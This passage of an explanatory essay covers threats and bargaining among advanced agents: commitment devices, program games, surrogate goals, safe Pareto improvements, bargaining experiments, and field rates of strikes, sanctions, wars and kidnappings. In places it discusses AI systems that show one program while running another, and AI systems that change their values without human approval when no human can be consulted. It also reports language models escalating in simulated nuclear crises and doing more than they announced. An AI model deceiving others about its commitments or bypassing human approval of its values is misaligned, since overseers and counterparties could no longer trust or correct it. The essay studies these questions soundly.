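DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this method can support any outcome that the agents could jointly bring about, provided each agent gets at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. This includes outcomes in which nothing is wasted. However, the theorem shows only that such equilibria exist. If A and B are both certain to fight in the example, neither can gain by changing its device, so war is an equilibrium too. If A's device offers a tough B $35 while B's requires $45, the two don't match and each side punishes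 the other.

The theorem also assumes that the agents share a prior and a source of randomness, and that they can reveal everything relevant. In its simplest form, each device cooperates only if the other devices are exactly the ones specified in advance. A device that would behave the same way but is written differently counts as a deviation, so a trivial difference could trigger the punishment.

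DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe computer programs that respond to what the other programs would do. They build on a method that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. Each program usually simulates the other and responds in kind, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise, two programs that simulated each other would never finish. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations is 20 steps long on average. The result is only approximately an equilibrium, because an agent might gain a little by exploiting programs that cooperate without simulating it.

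### Checking that a commitment is real

These results assume that an agent can read another agent's program and know that this program controls the other agent's actions. But an agent could show one program and run another, or run the program it showed while keeping a second, unconstrained system that can override it. A reliable inspection would therefore have to cover the hardware and anything else that could act for the same side.

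Clifton and colleagues also point to the computation needed for reliable commitment and disclosure. No general method can determine from a program's code how it will behave in every case. An agent could use simpler rules to make itself easier for others to understand, but it may then bargain badly in situations nobody foresaw.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects information failures to be especially likely between humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities, because such systems' abilities are hard to measure, their workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides would analyse the same information differently. AI systems might understand each other more easily, but those built in different ways could have similar trouble.

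Conditional disclosure protects an agent's secrets only if other agents can inspect its commitment device without learning those secrets. A country's device might be a treaty, which is separate from a secret such as the state of its army. An AI system's device and secrets may be parts of the same program, so an opponent that reads the whole program to check the commitment might also learn the lowest offer the system would accept. The agents would need a way to prove a fact about a program without showing the rest of it, or a neutral machine that reads both programs and reveals only that fact.

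AI systems may not have time to develop a way to prevent executed threats. Clifton and colleagues warn that strategic pressures could make it risky to adopt tools for cooperation when several powerful AI systems first appear. A system that expects its rival to overtake it soon may prefer to act before either can verify anything about the other, as a declining state might start a preventive war.

### When a little more commitment makes things worse

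Agents may learn to bind themselves before they learn to check each other's commitments. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model suggests that such failures become much more common as commitment attempts become more reliable, though the increase would be smaller if clashes were disastrous.

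A greater ability to commit can also do harm when only one side has it. In Fearon and Jin's example of hidden costs, wars are short because the government can't stop itself from improving its offer after each refusal. A government that could bind itself to its first offer might do so, since weak groups would then have no reason to wait for a better one. But any strong group would then have to fight until one side won.

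Partial progress in commitment and verification could lead to more executed threats, even if complete progress would nearly eliminate them. Agents that can neither commit nor verify often have to improve their offers or back down, while agents that can do both can agree on a plan and rely on it. The most dangerous case may be agents that can commit strongly but verify only slowly or unreliably.

### Threatening something that does not matter

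Another approach is to try to make threats harmless when agents do carry them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" for it the following year.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her own goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, because she genuinely dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice survives.

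Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal doesn't interfere with anything else Alice wants. Baumann thinks people would find it hard to change their goals this way but that advanced AI systems might manage it.

This works only if Bob prefers the new threat. If making the sphere is harder than committing murder, he will go on threatening murder. If it is much easier, or if the law forbids death threats but not threats to make the sphere, Alice may attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Baumann argues that the change should leave threats about as attractive as before. If it made them less profitable, threateners might punish Alice for it by targeting what she originally cared about.

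Alice must also respond to the two threats in nearly the same way. Bob gains more by threatening her life if she takes the threat to the sphere less seriously, and she hands over more money than before if she takes it more seriously. More precisely, according to DiGiovanni, the target should be as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate goal as to an equally credible threat against the real goal that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener then has a small reason to choose the surrogate and almost no reason to change its demands.

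This is harder to arrange if Bob knows things that Alice doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a case where only the threatener knows how much each threat would cost to carry out. Suppose Bob demands $30 and Alice refuses one time in ten. Killing her would cost Bob the equivalent of $10, and making the sphere would cost anything from $5 to $15, with every value equally likely. If Alice treats both threats alike, Bob threatens her life half the time.

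Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests making the surrogate a more attractive target. For example, Alice could be willing to pay $30.56 to prevent the sphere and $30 to save her life. The higher payment is just enough to get Bob to threaten the sphere instead, if making it would cost him $15 and he expects to have to do so only one time in ten. Alice would have to offer more if Bob were more likely to carry out his threat, and the amount would be $35 if she refused half of all demands.

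Bob must also believe that Alice has adopted the new goal. People usually infer what others want from what they do, and someone who never spends anything to prevent platinum spheres doesn't seem to care about them. Alice could make her new goal more believable by spending money on it, but this would be wasteful. Once she has the goal, she also has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who knows about it can use it to threaten her. Baumann therefore thinks she should announce the change before making it. AI systems might avoid the problem if others could inspect their goals, or if their designers gave them surrogate goals from the start.

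Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that such an agent would want to change its goals again. Alice now fears the sphere, so she has reason to add another surrogate goal to protect the first, or to remove the fear. Baumann replies that she could bind herself to keep her new goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory would not need to, because it could adopt a policy of acting as if it feared the sphere without changing its goals.

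Bob may also threaten both Alice's life and the sphere to put as much pressure on her as possible. Baumann's answer is a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If Alice dreads larger spheres more, Bob can increase the pressure by threatening a larger one. Another complication is that a threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her family, while a threat to make the sphere affects only her, unless they have all adopted related surrogate goals.

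Surrogate goals work only when the threatener has no interest in the harm itself. They don't stop a threatener that enjoys cruelty, or an invader that destroys a city to take it. A threatener that wants to impress later targets would also have to choose a substitute threat that requires it to give up enough to show its determination. DiGiovanni's condition helps here because it compares threats by how much the threatener gives up to carry them out.

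### The same clash without the harm

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, first published in 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer apply a similar idea to both sides of a dispute. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions demand it and send troops, the countries fight a devastating war. Neither parliament knows how the commissions will decide, and neither wants to make the decision itself.

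The parliaments can improve matters without knowing what their commissions will demand. They tell the commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones. The commissions now face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands in the same circumstances, but nobody fights if both demand the desert.

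To see the benefit, suppose that in the earlier example of two agents sharing 100, a clash harms each side by 100, on top of the loss of what they were sharing. The agents can send representatives who regret a harmless clash exactly as much as a harmful one, or they can make clashes harmless and tell everyone.

| What happens in a clash | Chance that each side insists | Chance of a clash | Average result for each |
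|---|---|---|---|
| Each side suffers a harm of 100 | 13% | 1.8% | 47.3 |
| No harm, but representatives treat it as a harm of 100 | 13% | 1.8% | 49.1 |
| No harm, and representatives know it | 40% | 16% | 42 |

With the right instructions, the agents are as likely to clash as before, but a clash does no harm beyond the loss of the 100. If the agents remove the harm without replacing its deterrent effect, they clash nine times as often, and both end up worse off than when clashes were dangerous.

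Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does. They also assume that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Given these assumptions, nobody has to predict how the representatives will bargain. The assumptions are mild, but they still require a representative that knows the war is imaginary to act as though it were real.

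Sometimes one side can make such an improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots choose between two projects while sharing a resource. One robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the other wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. But this also changes what the robot stands to gain from each project, and the other owner might fear losing the argument over which to choose. The first owner therefore also instructs the robot to value the projects as if it were still stealing.

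Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agents that commit to act on the result of a game with no stakes of its own, then write down their moves in it, rather than giving their representatives false preferences. A clash must still hurt the agents, since otherwise they would play differently, but they may be able to reduce the harm.

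In one example, two players of Chicken each lose 9 if both dare. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6, so they crash in 1 case out of 36. The second player can also concede fully, getting nothing while the other gets 8. It would never choose this option on its own, but the option raises their combined payoff from 6 to 8. By committing to use it and share the gains, the players can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Each still dares with probability 1/6, but when both dare, each now loses only 2 on average, and no other result is worse than before. To produce this average loss, they actually crash in 5 out of 12 cases where both dare and swerve in the rest.

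Payments can't help if the second player has no such option. Every outcome except a crash already gives the two players a combined 6, the most they can have, so they can't raise one player's payoff in any of those outcomes without lowering the other's. If they made only the crash less painful, they would dare more often.

The players can still avoid crashing by bringing in an outsider. Whenever both choose to dare, they swerve instead and pay the outsider 24, which leaves them as badly off as a crash would have. They sell the right to this payment in advance. A buyer who expects to receive it in 1 case out of 36 should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a unit for it, and selling at that price raises the players' combined average payoff from 5.3 to 6. They fear a clash as much as before, but it no longer destroys anything. This works only if a payment can match the loss from a crash, which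 is doubtful for a war.

### Whether each side would agree

An arrangement that makes both sides better off can still tempt each of them to cheat. In the example of sharing 100, one side could secretly choose a representative that always insists, because clashes would be harmless. Against an ordinary opponent, that side would average 60.7 instead of 49.1, and clashes would happen 13 per cent of the time. If both sides did this, they would clash every time and get nothing. A side that expects its opponent to cheat may do better by keeping clashes dangerous.

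The cheating does not have to be deliberate. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry that someone who plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might make different decisions in the meantime because of that plan. For example, a government that expects future wars to be harmless might take positions it would otherwise consider reckless.

DiGiovanni discusses two tests that an agent's demands might have to pass before others would join it. The first is whether the demands are the same as if the other side had refused to join, and the second is whether they are the same as if the agent had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether passing the first test is enough.

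*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that keep their original demands and renegotiate only after a clash. Suppose A insists on half the influence over the values of a powerful AI system, while B insists on 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiating programs, each makes its original demand and they still fail to agree. The programs then look for a less destructive result that both sides have said they would accept, such as a struggle for control without the device.

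DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent will be willing to use a program of this kind. If all of them do, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least. When two agents are sharing 100, each agent's least favorite efficient outcome is the other getting all of it. They may still waste the 100, but neither suffers any further harm, as in the second row of the table. The programs don't guarantee more because an agent that could expect more from a clash than from giving in completely would have less reason to give in.

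The most important assumption is that nobody bargains harder against an agent because it has offered a way out of the worst outcomes. This is plausible if the offer lapses when the other side becomes more aggressive. But DiGiovanni reports that one of the paper's algorithms makes the offer unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. He thinks this is easy to fix but hasn't yet confirmed it formally. The results also assume that agents choose their programs independently and can check how each program would have responded to others. An agent that can commit first and announce its commitment may face different incentives.

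The two sides may also disagree about which substitute to use, since one may gain more from a simulated war and the other from a payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size they studied. Allowing payments made improvements available much more often, but it also tended to make it harder to bargain over which one to choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an agent might refuse to take part in order to look aggressive.

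Some versions need less trust than others. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check only afterwards. These would suit agents that can't read each other's code but can punish a breach. Single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him, are possible historical precedents for less harmful substitutes. But the losers of a single combat could still send in their army. A simulated war, like Powell's lottery, replaces a real war only if the loser can't start one.

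DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Early systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

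## How often threats are carried out in experiments and in the historical record

Surrogate goals and programs that read each other's code are still mostly ideas, so people have had to threaten and bargain without them. Researchers have counted how often harm follows. In laboratory experiments, they can change one cause of conflict at a time, though usually with small stakes. Court files, strike statistics and histories of war cover serious harm but leave out many of the threats that worked.

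### Experiments that switch the causes of conflict on and off

Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) tested the two main explanations of war between rational states by randomly assigning people to bargaining games that varied in whether a shift in power created a commitment problem and whether one side had private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the frequency of conflict. Private information made no significant difference, but Quek made that comparison in games where power was also shifting. Private information may have little further effect on players who already have a strong reason to fight, so the result doesn't rule out that it causes conflict on its own.

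In Dustin Tingley's experiment in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), people bargained repeatedly while their relative strength changed. They wasted more when the game was more likely to continue. A longer future gave the side that was losing strength more to fear, although it usually helps people cooperate.

### Bargaining over an amount that only one side can see

Experiments on strikes test the effect of private information without a shift in power. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, had pairs of people divide a sum of money. One player knew the size of the sum, and the other knew only how likely each possible size was. The experiment compared games in which some disagreements were unavoidable, even under an arrangement that was efficient given what each player knew, with games in which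 an efficient arrangement could avoid them.

Whether the uninformed player has reason to hold out depends on what he can gain by it. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be $1 or $6. He can always get $1, but if he asks for more, he fails whenever the pie is small. Asking for $3 would still bring him $1.50 on average, so holding out can be worthwhile. If the pie is either $4 or $6, it isn't, because even getting the whole $6 half the time would bring him only $3 on average, less than the $4 he can always get. Forsythe and colleagues found that this distinction was very helpful in explaining when disagreements occurred. They also found that people differed considerably in their altruism and attitudes to risk, so the players could not have known each other's preferences as the theory assumes.

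Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended the design to six pie sizes, from $1 to $6. Each pair had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's share by moving markers along a scale, and neither got anything if time ran out. On average, 39 per cent of the 6,432 bargains failed.

Some of these failures would occur even between perfectly rational players. Suppose the pie is worth $4 and the informed player can keep $2 by admitting it. If he pretends that it is worth $3 and offers half of that, he keeps $2.50. He has no reason to lie only if bargains over $3 pies fail at least one time in five, since 0.8 × $2.50 = $2. The same reasoning applies to every pair of sizes, so bargains over smaller pies must fail at least as often as bargains over larger ones.

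Camerer and colleagues derived two equilibria. One favours efficiency, giving the uninformed player half of any pie up to $4 and $2 of any larger pie. The other favours equality and always splits the pie in half. The table compares the predictions of both equilibria with what people did. The last two rows assume that each pie size is equally likely.

| Size of the pie | Bargains that failed | Prediction of the efficient equilibrium | Prediction of the equal-split equilibrium |
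|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| $2 | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| $3 | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| $4 | 31% | 0 | 29% |
| $5 | 27% | 0 | 14% |
| $6 | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 39% | 20% | 36% |
| Share of all the money lost | 32% | 10% | 24% |

As the theory predicts, people failed to agree less often as the pie grew, but they still failed on almost a fifth of the $6 pies, which neither equilibrium can explain. Experience helped only slightly, with agreements about 3 percentage points more common in the second half of the 120 rounds. More than half of all agreements came in the last two seconds. Deals were about 5 percentage points less likely when the uninformed player's opening demand was $1 higher.

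The players could have avoided every failure if the uninformed player had always settled for $1 or less, but he would then have averaged at most $1, compared with $1.33 in the efficient equilibrium. He has the same reason to risk disagreement as the challenger in Fearon's model.

People also fail to agree when both sides have complete information. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people bargain over a sum that shrank as they delayed. Strikes were frequent and did not disappear with time. Camerer and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and others in which players divided points that were worth more money to one player than to the other. Between 10 and 20 per cent of those bargains failed, many because the players disputed whether to divide the points or the money equally. Each preferred the rule that favoured him. These disputes were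 small versions of the clash Kokotajlo fears between two sincere standards of fairness.

In a 1995 review, Roth noted that disagreements were about as common in experiments with complete information as in those with hidden information, and that rates outside the laboratory were similar. He doubted that hidden information was the underlying cause. Camerer and colleagues' results partly resolve this doubt, since hidden information explains well why bargaining fails more often over small amounts than over large ones, though not why it fails so often over large amounts.

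### Reputation in the laboratory

In Jung, Kagel and Levin's *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), one player acted as a monopolist and faced eight potential rivals in turn, as in Selten's chain-store game. Weak monopolists, who would have earned more against any single rival by giving in, often fought early rivals, even when the experiment included no strong monopolists for them to imitate. The results contradicted several predictions of the standard model of reputation, but players were clearly willing to carry out threats to deter later rivals.

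*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs to compare defenders who faced four challengers with defenders who faced eight. The participants, recruited at Princeton, knew that one defender in three was a committed fighter. Ordinary defenders earned 300 points when a challenger stayed out, 160 when they gave in and 70 when they fought. In a separate experiment with one challenger, ordinary defenders chose to fight 8 per cent of the time, which suggests that few of them enjoyed fighting for its own sake.

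With eight challengers, the theory predicts that every defender would fight any of the first three who entered, so none of them should enter. In the experiment, more than four-fifths of first challengers entered when there were four in all, and about the same share entered when there were eight. Most ordinary defenders gave in to the first challenger. But a third of defenders were committed, meaning their payoffs gave them reason to fight. If they did fight, at least a quarter of first encounters ended in a fight, where the theory predicted none.

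Reputations did form later. From the third challenger onwards, defenders that had never backed down often deterred people, who were much more likely to challenge a defender that had. Ordinary defenders who had not yet given in kept fighting until the second-last challenger, longer than they should have according to the theory. Those with seven more challengers to deter were also 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those with only three more, although in theory they should have fought it more often.

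Defenders' explanations suggest that they reasoned very differently. Some took the 160 points every time without considering what later challengers would see, while others thought it best to fight every challenger except the last. Even after playing the eight-challenger series four times, ordinary defenders gave in to the first challenger about half the time. Tingley and Walter argue that this made entering early a reasonable gamble, and that the fights that followed came from doubts about how well other people reasoned.

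### Strikes, trials, sanctions and wars

The rates below come from settings where people usually have time to calculate. They are shares of quite different things, so comparing them directly would be misleading.

| Threatened harm | Cases counted | Share that ended in the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at a large American employer, 1970–1989 | Contract negotiations | About 10% |
| Strike or lockout under Canadian federal labour law, recent years | Disputes handled by federal mediators | About 4% |
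| Trial in an American federal court, 2002 | Civil cases closed | 1.8% |
| Economic sanctions, 1945–2005 | Cases in which a government threatened or imposed them | About 60% |
| War between states since 1816 | Disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force | About 4% |
| Death of a hostage in Italy, late 1960s to late 1990s | People kidnapped for ransom | About 12% |

Strike rates are the most informative, because contracts expire on known dates and strikes can be counted as a share of all expiring contracts, whether or not anyone made a threat. When a contract expires, a union can strike, settle, or hold out, with its members working under the old contract while talks continue. Unions held out in nearly half of the American negotiations. Holding out costs both sides less than a strike, so a low strike rate is partly due to unions having a milder way to apply pressure. The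 U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 424 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers in 1974 and 31 in 2024. But large unionised workplaces also became rarer, so these counts do not show that a given negotiation is now much less likely to lead to a stoppage.

Trials have become rare too. Marc Galanter's *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) found that 11.5 per cent of federal civil cases ended in a trial in 1962, compared with 1.8 per cent in 2002. The share has since fallen below 1 per cent. Not all the other cases settle, because judges dismiss many of them or decide them without a trial. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers estimated in *What Is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (2009) that about two-thirds of cases in two federal districts settled. Even when a case settles, the plaintiff may already have carried out much of the threat, because settlement can come after years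 of legal fees.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (2014), by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, describes the 1,412 cases behind the figure for sanctions. The figure includes sanctions that governments imposed without a prior threat, so the share of threats carried out is probably lower than 60 per cent. That share is still far higher than the rates for strikes or war. Sanctions often cost a large economy little, and a government may want to impose them to satisfy voters at home even if they change nothing abroad. Both make the threat more believable, but they also give the government less reason to avoid carrying it out.

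The Correlates of War project, which compiles data on conflicts between states, lists about 2,400 militarised disputes since 1816 and just under 100 wars. That is roughly one war for every 25 disputes, though several disputes may have led to the same war. Many disputes involve smaller uses of force, such as seizing a fishing boat, which count as executed threats if someone threatened them beforehand.

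Sechser's data are more relevant because every case contains an explicit demand backed by a military threat. Targets fully met about two in five of the 210 such demands made between 1918 and 2001. Not all of the rest led to executed threats, since some targets met part of the demand and some threateners backed down. Still, these demands failed much more often than labour negotiations do, although war harms both sides far more than a strike. States can't call on a court to enforce a settlement, and they seldom have a fixed routine for negotiating one.

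### Hostages

In Italy, criminals kidnapped nearly 700 people for ransom between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, and about 80 of the hostages never came home. Some of them may have died of illness or been killed because they had seen a kidnapper's face, so the figure probably overstates how often kidnappers carried out a threat to kill a hostage because the family refused to pay.

*Ransom Kidnapping* (2015), an entry by Vannini, Detotto and McCannon in the Encyclopedia of Law and Economics, calls kidnapping a prime example of a rational crime. It explains that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces the number of kidnappings but may make the remaining ones longer and deadlier. Italy adopted this policy in 1991, when it began freezing the assets of hostages' families. Such a policy can raise the share of hostages who die but still reduce the number of deaths if it prevents enough kidnappings.

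Experienced negotiators seem to make a large difference to whether hostages survive. Anja Shortland's *Kidnap* (2019) describes how the insurers that cover ransoms use specialists to keep payments predictable and to persuade kidnappers that they can get no more. Nearly all insured hostages come home. This fits Selten's kidnapping game, in which hostages die when the kidnapper expects too much. However, insured hostages also tend to have employers who can pay, and professional kidnappers want to stay in business.

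Hostages can suffer severely when their government refuses to pay ransom. In *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman examined the cases of 1,185 Westerners taken by militant, terrorist and pirate groups. Among hostages of jihadist groups, about eight in ten from the European Union were freed, compared with one in four Americans. Several European governments had reportedly paid ransoms, while the United States refused. Some captors also valued killing Americans for its own sake, so the difference is not entirely due to the refusal to pay.

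### Threats that leave no record

A threat that works perfectly may leave no record, as when a government never plans an invasion because it expects retaliation, or a firm avoids a lawsuit by paying a customer's claim at once. Rates based on recorded threats therefore tend to overstate how often threats end in harm.

In the late 1970s, American law made it much more likely that the United States would punish countries that sought nuclear weapons. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that this threat discouraged countries from starting weapons programmes, especially those that depended on the United States. The sanctions that were imposed fell mainly on countries that had already decided they could bear them, and did little to stop programmes already under way, so the policy looks like a failure if judged by those cases alone.

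The same problem affects research on war. Scholars distinguish general deterrence, which keeps states from challenging each other, from immediate deterrence, which aims to stop a particular challenger once a crisis has begun. A crisis enters the record only after general deterrence has failed. Fearon pointed out in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) that this can reverse the apparent effect of a strong threat.

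Suppose that 1,000 states are tempted to attack a neighbour that has a powerful protector. A weak promise of protection deters 800 of them. The other 200 start a crisis, and 60 of these crises end in war. A stronger promise would deter 950. Only the 50 most determined would start a crisis, and 30 of these crises would end in war. The stronger promise halves the number of wars but doubles the share of crises that end in war, from 30 to 60 per cent. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that strong promises cause wars.

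Fearon used this reasoning to explain a puzzling result in data that Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected on 58 crises between 1885 and 1984. In each crisis, a state tried to protect another from attack, and 34 of these attempts succeeded. Formal allies did no better than other protectors, and in some analyses they did worse. A challenger that threatens a country with a formal ally already knows about the alliance, so it is probably more determined than most.

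*Deterrence theory* (2010), a review of the field, reports that states without nuclear weapons do not seem especially cautious towards nuclear-armed opponents, and cites this as evidence against the view that nuclear weapons are inherently stabilising. But if the evidence comes from disputes that have already started, it is little help in estimating how many challenges nuclear weapons prevent.

The record also omits bluffs that the target ignored and everyone forgot, which are harder to assess. Including them would lower the share of threats carried out. It may also omit unspoken threats that were carried out but that no historian recognised, and including those would raise the share. Selection affects rates much more than totals because researchers can count most wars and large strikes but can only guess how many threats preceded them.

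### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model publicly announced its next move and privately chose what to do, without seeing the opponent's choice. Its action matched its announcement about 70 per cent of the time. Most announcements were not conditional on anything the other side did, so this figure is not the share of threats carried out. Above the lowest levels of escalation, one model, Claude Sonnet 4, usually did more than it had announced.

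In the simulated games, one side took a nuclear action, ranging from an alert to an attack, in 268 cases, and the opponent de-escalated in only a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In most games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. A full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of these a random accident built into the simulation had turned a lesser attack into an all-out one.

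These results show that some language models, since surpassed by stronger ones, escalate readily when asked to play national leaders, but they are little evidence of how ideally rational agents would act. The models had learned from human writing about crises, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which removed much of the shared interest in settling that makes executed threats puzzling. The models also misjudged each other badly. For example, GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when it faced one, which surprised opponents that had learned to expect restraint.

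### What these rates suggest about more rational agents

Agents more rational than people would avoid some of this harm. Players in Camerer and colleagues' experiment lost 32 per cent of the money available to them, compared with 10 or 24 per cent in the two equilibria. Better reasoning would have saved about two-thirds or a quarter of that loss, depending on which equilibrium the players reached. The rest came from hidden information and would remain unless the informed player could prove how much money was available. Better reasoning would also have prevented many of the early fights in Tingley and Walter's experiment, but only if the challengers could count on the defenders to reason well too.

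Yet people sometimes avoid conflict because they do not follow a strategic argument to its end. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of language models repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking was better for each side in any single round, but peace was better for both than a mutual attack. When the length of the game was unknown, 65 per cent of 80 games ended in an attack, usually in the first round. Allowing the models to exchange messages reduced this to 42.5 per cent. When the tenth round was known to be the last, every game ended in an attack, and the models' written reasoning often worked backwards from the final round, as Selten's argument does. The attacks did not carry out threats, and the models could not make binding agreements, but the result illustrates how a sound argument can lead both sides to a worse outcome.

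It is also hard to tell which of the harms in the historical record were mistakes. *Deterrence theory* notes that proving an act irrational would require showing that the agent knowingly chose against its own preferences, given the situation as it saw it. A union that strikes for a month and then accepts the employer's first offer may have misjudged the employer, or it may have taken a reasonable risk and been unlucky. We therefore can't subtract people's errors from the strike rate to get the rate for rational agents.

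The record is least informative about agents that can bind themselves irrevocably. Governments, unions and kidnappers can usually change their minds, and many recorded threats ended harmlessly because they did. An agent that had handed its decision to a machine could not back down, though its opponent might be more careful about provoking it. These field rates all come from settings where such commitments are uncommon, so we can't use them to judge which effect would be larger.

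## From the frequency of executed threats to the amount of suffering

About one in ten large American contract negotiations led to a strike, while about one in 25 militarised disputes between states led to a war. Wars still cause far more suffering, because each one is so much worse than a strike. To get from the frequency of executed threats to the amount of suffering, we need four quantities: the number of threats that agents make (N), the share that targets defy (d), the share of defiance that threateners punish (p) and the harm that each punishment does (H). The expected total is

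N × d × p × H.

Suppose that petty criminals make a million threats. One target in 20 defies them, and they punish one defiance in five, doing a harm of 10 each time. They carry out 10,000 threats and do 100,000 units of harm. Now suppose that powerful states make 1,000 threats. One target in 100 defies them, and they punish half of these, doing a harm of 100,000 each time. They carry out only five threats but do 500,000 units of harm. The states carry out a smaller share of their threats, and far fewer in all, yet they do five times as much damage. (If threateners also punish targets that complied but looked guilty, d has to include those targets.)

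The four quantities also affect each other, since a more severe threat may deter more targets. In *Crime and Punishment*, an influential essay on the economics of law enforcement, Becker (1974) noted that almost all theories of crime predict that likelier or heavier punishment reduces offences, "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly". The size of this reduction determines whether heavier punishment raises or lowers the total harm. If punishments become ten times as severe and the number of executed threats falls to a twentieth, the total halves. If the number only halves, the total rises fivefold. Becker added that people with experience of the courts generally thought the chance of punishment mattered more than its severity.

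### When the forbidden act stays the same

In the standard economic model, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a person breaks a rule if the gain from doing so exceeds the expected punishment. Suppose that a target's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the deterrer always punishes defiance with a harm of H. A share H/100 of targets comply and the rest defy, so the expected harm per target is

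H(1 − H/100).

This is 16 when H is 20, 25 when H is 50, and 9 when H is 90. It is zero when H is 100 or more, because nobody defies the threat. Making a light punishment heavier deters some targets but hurts those who still defy the threat more. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same trade-off for prison sentences. In this example, the extra pain outweighs the extra deterrence until H reaches 50.

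If the deterrer punishes only some of the time, the expected harm depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Inflicting 50 every time and inflicting 500 one time in ten lead to the same expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that if offenders care only about the average sentence, a longer sentence with a proportionally lower chance of capture leaves offenders' total time in prison unchanged. However, the rarer punishment concentrates the harm on a tenth as many targets, which is worse on any moral view that gives extra weight to extreme suffering.

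The idea that a severe enough threat does no harm has a long history in the economics of crime. Shavell (1987), in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, showed that if courts had perfect information, the best system of costly punishments would never impose any, because it would deter everyone who could be deterred. Real courts lack such information, so they do impose them. *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence* (1992) describes the puzzle that, by this reasoning, the efficient policy for every crime seems to be an arbitrarily severe punishment with an arbitrarily small chance of capture.

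Marginal deterrence is one reason to avoid such a policy. If kidnapping already carries the heaviest possible penalty, a kidnapper faces no further penalty for killing the hostage. A second reason is that some targets will defy any threat, perhaps because they misunderstand it or can't comply. If one target in 100 does so in the example, the expected harm at a severity of 100 is 1 instead of zero. At 1,000 it is 10, and at 10,000 it is 100, four times the earlier peak. When the threatened harm is large enough, even a tiny rate of error can therefore account for most of the expected harm.

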